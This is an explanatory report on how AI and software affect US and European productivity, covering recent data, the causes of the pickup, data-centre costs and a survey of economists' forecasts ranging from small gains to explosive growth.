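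Productivity growth outside these industries has improved somewhat over longer periods. Human Resources Director reports that the analyst Eric Basmajian compared information, professional services and finance with the rest of the private economy. Output per worker in those three sectors has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from 2.2% between 2005 and 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The three sectors produce about a quarter of private output, so their faster growth added roughly 0.7 points to national productivity growth, while faster growth elsewhere added 0.4.

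*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that retailing was among the four largest contributors to growth in output per hour between late 2022 and mid-2025, along with information, professional services and real estate. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of information. But the industries with the smallest contributions, which together produced 64% of national output, added nothing on balance. Gains before the pandemic were smaller but more widely spread.

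### What caused the pickup

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that generative AI has so far had only a small effect on national productivity and that the pickup in productivity probably has older causes. A Financial Times analysis, summarised by Human Resources Director, also dates the pickup to 2022, when interest rates rose and today's AI agents did not yet exist. Many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. If such a company lets ten of its 100 workers go and sells as much as before, its output per worker rises by 11% without any new technology.

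Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, give software far more credit. American output per hour grew by 0.8% a year between 2012 and 2017 and by 2.0% a year between 2017 and 2024. They estimate that software contributed 0.4 percentage points in the first period and 1.0 in the second, about half of both the later growth and the acceleration. They calculate the gain from making software separately from the gain from using it:

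- **Making software** contributed 0.37 points a year after 2017. Software industries produce about 6.3% of business output, and their TFP grew by 5.6% a year. Multiplying the two, as in Hulten's theorem, gives roughly this result.
- **Using software** contributed 0.67 points. About 6.9% of business income goes to the owners of software, including the results of software research, and the amount of software per hour worked grew by nearly 10% a year.

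About a third of the contribution from using software came from the software industries, which use software to make more software. Making software and using it in those industries together contributed about 0.6 percentage points a year. The remaining 0.45 points, a little over a fifth of all growth in output per hour, came from giving workers in other industries more software.

The calculation assumes that software earns its owners what it adds to output. It does not measure whether those workers produced more. If a hospital bought a records system that wasted its doctors' time, this method would still count the system as adding to output per hour and would record the lost time as lower TFP.

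The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by AI. Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI. Bontadini and colleagues count all business software and treat its growth as a sign of progress in AI. They point out that researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017, the year productivity began to speed up in their figures, but they accept that establishing a link would take more research. ChatGPT was not available for the first five of the seven years after 2017, and much business software has little to do with AI. Software could therefore explain half of the acceleration while generative AI explains very little of it.

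Comparing industries gives some support to the idea that AI contributed to the pickup in productivity growth. Çakır Melek and Miller found that where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, output per hour tended to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster. But AI use accounted for only 19% of the variation in growth between industries, and for less than 3% of the variation in how much their contributions to national productivity growth had changed since before the pandemic. The second figure is better evidence of what caused the pickup, because productivity in industries such as information was already growing quickly before they had generative AI.

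Morgan Stanley attributes most of the gains to heavy investment in AI-related industries rather than to firms elsewhere changing how they work. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues similarly that output per hour has risen while TFP has stagnated, as happens when workers get more equipment. By November, Morgan Stanley had noticed falling employment in some industries highly exposed to AI, according to the Chinese news service Zhitong Finance. It thought AI had probably contributed to job cuts in data processing, software and lending, but considered these cuts a minor cause of productivity growth so far. Supporters of the J-curve would add that firms still reorganising around AI look less productive than they are.

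Official figures may also miss some of AI's spread. If a builder buys a program outright, statisticians count it as part of the builder's capital. If she subscribes to an online AI service, they count her payment as a purchase and the software as the provider's capital. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) warn that such subscriptions make it harder to see how much AI other industries use. They also find signs that firms have not yet invested enough in reorganising their work.

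### Why Europe gained less

European firms could buy most of the same software as American firms, but it raised their productivity less. Bontadini and colleagues found that from 2015 to 2019, software added 0.47 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in the United States and about 0.2 in ten European Union countries. The true gap was probably wider, because only the European figures include software research.

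Making software contributed 0.04 points in Europe and 0.17 in the United States, which explains only about half of the gap. Using software added 0.30 points in the United States and about half as much in Europe, mainly because American firms increased their stock of software faster. Evidently, firms in different places do not invest equally in software even when the same low price is available to all of them.

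These figures end before generative AI arrived, but the gap does not seem to have closed since. According to the Financial Times analysis, productivity has recently risen in America but barely in Britain or continental Europe.

### More code, but not more downloads

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. These results matter because software companies should be among the first to benefit if AI makes software much cheaper to write.

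Before releasing a program, a company must also decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what fails. If these tasks do not speed up, they become weak links that limit the gain from faster coding. In Jones and Tonetti's equation for complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a 180% increase in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding accounted for 36% of the cost of a release. Even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56%. These figures are an illustration rather than an estimate, and the 56% limit would rise if AI also took over reviewing and testing.

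People also have limited time to try new programs, so more releases may only mean more competition for the same users. But download counts miss programs that firms write for themselves. A hospital could use AI to write a scheduling tool for its own wards, which might save its staff many hours without appearing in an app store.

Cheaper coding has not yet made software cheaper to buy. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. The price index may not fully adjust for these improvements. AI models themselves have become much cheaper, but ordinary business software has not yet had the price collapse implied by the cheap-input argument.

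### What data centres cost everyone else

Companies are building data centres so quickly that they raise some costs for other industries. Carollo and colleagues found steep price rises for goods that data centres need, such as memory chips. Together with higher software prices, these increases were large enough to raise American inflation. Makers of phones, cars and medical scanners also need memory chips, so they may have to pay more even if they don't use AI.

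Data centres also compete with other builders for workers. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in October 2026 that employment in the industries most exposed to AI was about 10,000 jobs below trend over three months, and that hiring for AI-related construction had roughly made up the difference. But an office worker who loses her job cannot easily become an electrician, so a housebuilder may have to raise pay to keep his electricians. If electrical work is 3% of the price of a house and electricians' pay rises by 10%, the house costs up to 0.3% more. That would offset nearly a third of the 1% a buyer could save from free design.

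Electricity can become more expensive in a similar way where data centres are built faster than power stations and transmission lines. The effect varies because some regulators make data centres pay for new lines, while others spread the cost over all customers. If electricity made up 2% of the care home's costs and its price rose by 20%, the home's total costs would rise by 0.4%, offsetting two fifths of the 1% it could save from free software.

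Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, so some of these increases should be temporary. But a new memory-chip factory takes several years to build, and an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Until supply catches up, a housebuilder or care home that makes little use of AI may lose more from these higher costs than it gains from AI.

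## Forecasts for the whole economy and what they assume

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a gain of less than 1% over ten years to growth of 30% a year, which would make the economy nearly 14 times as large over the same period. Most forecasters agree that AI can do or speed up a lot of desk work, but they disagree much more about physical and face-to-face work.

A short calculation shows why that disagreement matters. If all cognitive work became free, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 50% more output at σ = 0.5. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth. This would be extraordinary for a rich country but far short of 30%, and the extra growth would end once all cognitive work was free. Anyone who forecasts much more must assume either that cognitive work can easily replace other work (a σ close to one or above) or that machines will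 soon do the other work too.

### Counting the tasks AI can do

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each:

20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating within ten years × 14.4% saved on each ≈ 0.66% more TFP after ten years

The 23% came from research on computer vision, which compared the cost of automating visual tasks with the wages this would save. Acemoglu assumed that AI would cut labour costs by 27%, the average gain in two early experiments on office writing and customer service. Labour is a little over half the cost of such tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. He thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn, and he lowered the figure to 0.53% to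 allow for harder ones.

The formula, a version of Hulten's theorem, works well for small changes, but its inputs keep AI at roughly its 2023 level for ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu also set aside the most important ways AI could affect the economy. For example, if AI helps chemists discover a better battery, the benefit to drivers doesn't come from savings on any task he counted.

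Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and replaced his inputs. They argued that AI affects more tasks than he assumed, and that falling computing costs would make more of them worth automating. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of productivity growth a year, with a middle value of about 0.7, or roughly 7% over ten years. A gain of 7% doesn't require extreme assumptions. If 60% of tasks are exposed, half of those are worth automating, and automation makes each of them 23% cheaper, the gain is 6.9%.

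Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same approach and counts a job as exposed if AI could do at least half of its activities. It forecasts a gain of only 1.5% by 2035, so careful economists evidently get very different answers from the same formula.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) allowed for AI models that keep improving. Merali gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks and randomly assigned them one of 13 AI models or none. Each additional year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. If that continued for ten years, a task would take 57% less time. Merali put his results into Acemoglu's framework and estimated that better models could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade.

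The 20% gain depends on wide use as well as better models. Even if Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks (20% × 23%) needed no labour, his formula would give a gain of only 2.5%. To add 20%, savings as large as Merali's would have to apply to about half of all tasks or more, which is roughly all desk work.

His experiment also suggests that some desk work is harder to speed up. AI raised participants' earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software. Participants had to use a chat window, so newer systems that operate the software themselves might do better. Later generations of models produced better work on their own, but participants' work with them was no better, apparently because people stopped once the result was good enough.

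### Industries that do not improve

A task count leaves out how industries affect each other. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, included these effects in a 2024 paper. In their model, industries buy from one another, so cheaper insurance or accounting also lowers a haulier's costs. It also allows for the cost disease, because AI raises productivity much more in finance and information services than in farming or construction. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per hour.

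The cost disease matters little when the forecast gains are this small. Suppose half the economy becomes 20% more productive and the other half does not improve. Total output would rise by 9.5% if each half kept its share of spending, and by 9.1% if the two were complements with σ = 0.5 and workers could not move. If the first half instead became ten times as productive, output would rise by 216% under the first assumption and 82% under the second. Forecasters can therefore largely ignore slow-improving sectors when they expect modest gains over ten years, but not when they expect AI to transform desk work completely.

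Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. The reasons he gave on his blog in early 2025 have more to do with institutions than with the technology. Government, health care, education and nonprofits make up a large part of the American economy, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly. A public school or hospital rarely closes because a rival uses better software. The cost disease also gives these industries a growing share of total spending. As AI becomes more capable, progress depends more on the remaining human steps, such as approvals, trials and negotiations.

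An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the economy 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. Cowen based the half-point figure on his own judgement rather than a model. Hospitals and schools have a record of slow adoption, which supports that part of his argument. He would be wrong if patients and pupils could get most of what they need without these institutions, much as ride-hailing passengers bypassed licensed taxis.

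### What freezing automation in 1950 would have cost

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on the history of automation. Their main equation divides TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = (people's own improvement at their tasks + other improvements) + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

Jones and Tonetti take most of their numbers from national accounts, but they rely on ChatGPT's estimates for how fast tasks passed from people to machines. Those estimates imply that machines in private business have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950.

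If σ = 0.3, a transfer of that speed would by itself account for all the measured growth in labour productivity. The first part of the equation would then be about −0.1% a year, so nearly all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP would have to come from the second part. For that to happen, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

If machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in the machines would then have added very little, so at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared.

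The 87% estimate is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If tasks passed to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Their January draft put the loss at essentially all TFP growth, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The broader finding, that improving machines only at tasks they already do brings smaller and smaller gains, is more certain because it follows from any σ well below one.

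### Two simulations of the future

To make their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more research. In one simulation, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the other, every industry's machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do.

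The results have changed between Jones and Tonetti's January draft, their March draft and the slides that Jones presented in May.

| | Past pace: income above trend in 2040 | Past pace: income above trend in 2060 | Computer pace: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | no separate simulation |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% a year |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13.0% a year |

The "trend" is growth of 2% a year, the rate at which American income per person has grown for about 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. The assumed elasticity, σ, has also changed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that, in Jones's latest essay, replacing half of all inputs, including all cognitive labour, would raise GDP by 19%. The free-task formula gives 19% when σ = 0.2, but 35% when σ = 0.3, the value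 in the March draft.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

If Φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating without limit. At the past pace of automation, Φ is (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3%, or just under one, so a moderate increase in that pace would be enough to cross the threshold. At the computer industry's pace, with an automation rate of about 4%, Φ is about two. Weak links would still delay the result. In the March simulation, incomes take about 40 years to explode even with Φ at two.

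Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome between them. So far the economy has been much closer to the slow simulation. In the March draft, the fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the growth rate of American output per hour between 2017 and 2024. Jones also uses driverless cars to show how long it can take to automate the last weak links. In 2005, robot cars completed a desert race run by an American military research agency, but twenty years later most taxis still had drivers. He nonetheless believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

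Coey, who wrote in March about the January draft, doubts that this kind of model can persuade anyone who expects rapid progress. Besides the points about bottlenecks and digital workers, he raises three objections:

- The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that makes AI itself better before it improves anything else.
- It takes the difficulty of finding new ideas from past data. AI may change that by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.
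- Each task goes entirely to a person or to a machine. If people and machines do the hardest tasks together, better machines also make people more productive at those tasks.

The first two could make desk work and research much cheaper, much sooner. They would not do physical work, such as washing patients or wiring houses, unless the new ideas also led to better robots. The third applies directly to such work, but the evidence from people-centred sectors is not very encouraging. AI has saved doctors and teachers a few minutes a day, and care homes with robots did not need fewer carers.

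### Cheap intelligence in a physical economy

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build their model around the division between desk work and everything else. Their "intelligence sector" covers whatever people can do remotely. Their "physical sector" covers work that requires someone or something to be present, including surgery and classroom teaching, so it combines this report's physical and people-centred sectors. Output depends on both, through the same kind of equation that Jones and Tonetti use for two complementary tasks.

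When σ is below one and intelligence becomes abundant, output approaches a ceiling that only more physical production can raise, an effect called saturation. A better recipe can help a cook, but after a certain point further improvements hardly matter, and the meal still needs a cook and a kitchen.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. If half of all spending goes on each sector and physical production stays the same, unlimited intelligence doubles output at σ = 0.5 and multiplies it by five at σ = 0.7. Kording and Marinescu take their value from a study of how easily capital replaces labour in manufacturing, which found values between 0.5 and 0.7. Nobody knows whether the same range applies to thinking and physical work across the whole economy.

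In the model, workers whose desk jobs disappear move to physical work, which raises physical production but puts downward pressure on pay there. With a fixed amount of AI capital, wages at first rise as automation makes the economy more productive, then fall as more people compete for the remaining work. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off instead of falling. Kording and Marinescu recommend investing in physical equipment, which makes the workers who move into physical work more productive.

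Some of their evidence for saturation is weak. They note that very intelligent people are not proportionately more successful, but this covers only the narrow range of human ability and reveals little about what millions of capable AI models could do together. Their evidence on research is more relevant, because the number of researchers has grown for decades while each contributes less to economic growth.

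Their strongest assumption is that physical capital will remain scarce. They point out that the price of using AI for a given task has been halving about every six months, while the price of an average industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. In Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work, wages, jobs*, Kording said that "we kind of need actual stuff". The economy does need physical goods, but how fast machines could make them is still uncertain. If AI designed robots that could build more robots, physical production would also grow quickly, and the ceiling would rise.

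### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the opposing case in a 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth, which they define as growth about ten times as fast as today's. An economy that doubles its factories, machines and workers can roughly double its output. If the extra people also have new ideas, output more than doubles. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth gradually accelerated. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so the number of workers no longer kept up with output.

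AI could restore that link. If machines could do nearly everything workers do, companies could add labour by spending their profits on building more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu identified three sources of rapid growth: the return of this feedback, how fast a machine workforce could expand, and the jump in output as machines took over many tasks in a short time. They considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. Still, they concluded only that explosive growth was plausible, and that nobody should be highly confident in it.

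GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, simulates this argument. Investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. As automation nears completion, simulated growth far exceeds anything in the history of rich countries. But in the basic version, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computing power used to develop it, with no separate stage for building and installing millions of robots.

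Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.3), provided machines can eventually do all of them. Bayesian Investor likewise argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030 because he thinks the software now mostly needs more data and computing power, and the hardware needs only ordinary engineering. Jones's slow simulation implies a date in the 2040s or later.

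Capable robots would still be few in 2030. Even if makers of humanoid robots doubled their output every year from 2025, there would be only about 800,000 robots by the end of 2030, or one for every 200 American workers. At that rate, there would be as many robots as American workers in 2038. Growth of 30% in 2040 is therefore arithmetically possible, but output would have to double every year for over a decade without a serious shortage of motors, metals, factories or electricity.

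The robots must also earn enough to pay for more robots. If an economy's workforce consisted of robots, its growth rate would be roughly

(share of output reinvested × yearly output per robot ÷ price of a robot) − share of robots that wear out each year

Suppose a robot costs $90,000, produces $60,000 of output a year and lasts three years, and the economy reinvests half its output. Each year the economy adds a third to its stock of robots, but a third wear out, so there is no growth. If the price fell to $45,000, growth would be 33% a year. This calculation leaves out the cost of computing, energy and land, but it shows that explosive growth depends on machines being cheap and durable as well as intelligent.

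Investors are already betting on large gains. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, study five large American technology companies whose capital spending is forecast to rise from $155 billion in 2022 to $755 billion in 2026, about 2.4% of American GDP. They calculate how much more productive the AI sector would have to become to justify this spending. In their scenarios, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030 and makes up 8% to 39% of the economy.

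This method reveals companies' expectations, which can be wrong. At the peak of the late-1990s boom, investment in telecommunications reached about 1.5% of GDP, and many of the firms later went bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter also assume that productivity jumps only in the AI sector, so their results cannot show whether builders or nurses would become more productive. They say it is highly uncertain how far physical and intelligence work complement each other.

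### What each forecast assumes

| Forecast | Expected gain | Can cheap thinking replace other work? | Robots | Speed of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% in ten years | Hardly matters for so small a change | Play almost no part | 23% of exposed tasks in ten years |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year | Only partly, so the cost disease reduces the gain | Not in the main estimates | Moderate to fast |
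| Aghion and Bunel | About 0.7 points a year | Same formula as Acemoglu | Play little part | Faster, as computing gets cheaper |
| Merali | About 20% in ten years | Same framework as Acemoglu | Not tested | Wide use of steadily improving models |
| Cowen | About 0.5 points a year | No, people remain bottlenecks | Play little part | Slow in government, health care and education |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pace | Income about 15% above trend in 2060, in Jones's May slides | With difficulty | Improve as machines have since 1950 | About 2% of remaining tasks a year |
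| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Growth of 13% a year in 2040, in Jones's May slides | With difficulty | Improve as fast as computers | About 4% of remaining tasks a year at first |
| Kording and Marinescu | A ceiling set by physical production | With difficulty | Improve much more slowly than AI | Fast for desk work only |
| Erdil and Besiroglu; GATE | Up to about ten times today's growth | Matters less once machines do nearly everything | Can do nearly all physical work | Rapid |
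| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Matters less once machines do nearly everything | Match a typical person by about 2030 | Rapid |

The forecasts of slow growth depend on the assumptions that σ will stay well below one and that machines will take over physical and face-to-face tasks about as slowly as in the past. The fall in computers' share of income since 2000 supports the first assumption, and a few years of rising spending on AI are not yet strong evidence against it. The second would look doubtful if robots began to do whole jobs in ordinary homes, in hospitals and on building sites, rather than single tasks in places designed for them.

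The forecasts of explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly all tasks and that there are enough of these machines. Progress in desk work is not sufficient evidence for either assumption. Better evidence would be robots that work for months with little human attention, robot prices that halve every year or two, and factories that can double their output repeatedly. If general-purpose robots are still rare and need frequent help in the early 2030s, growth of 30% by 2040 will be very unlikely, however good AI has become at mathematics or programming.
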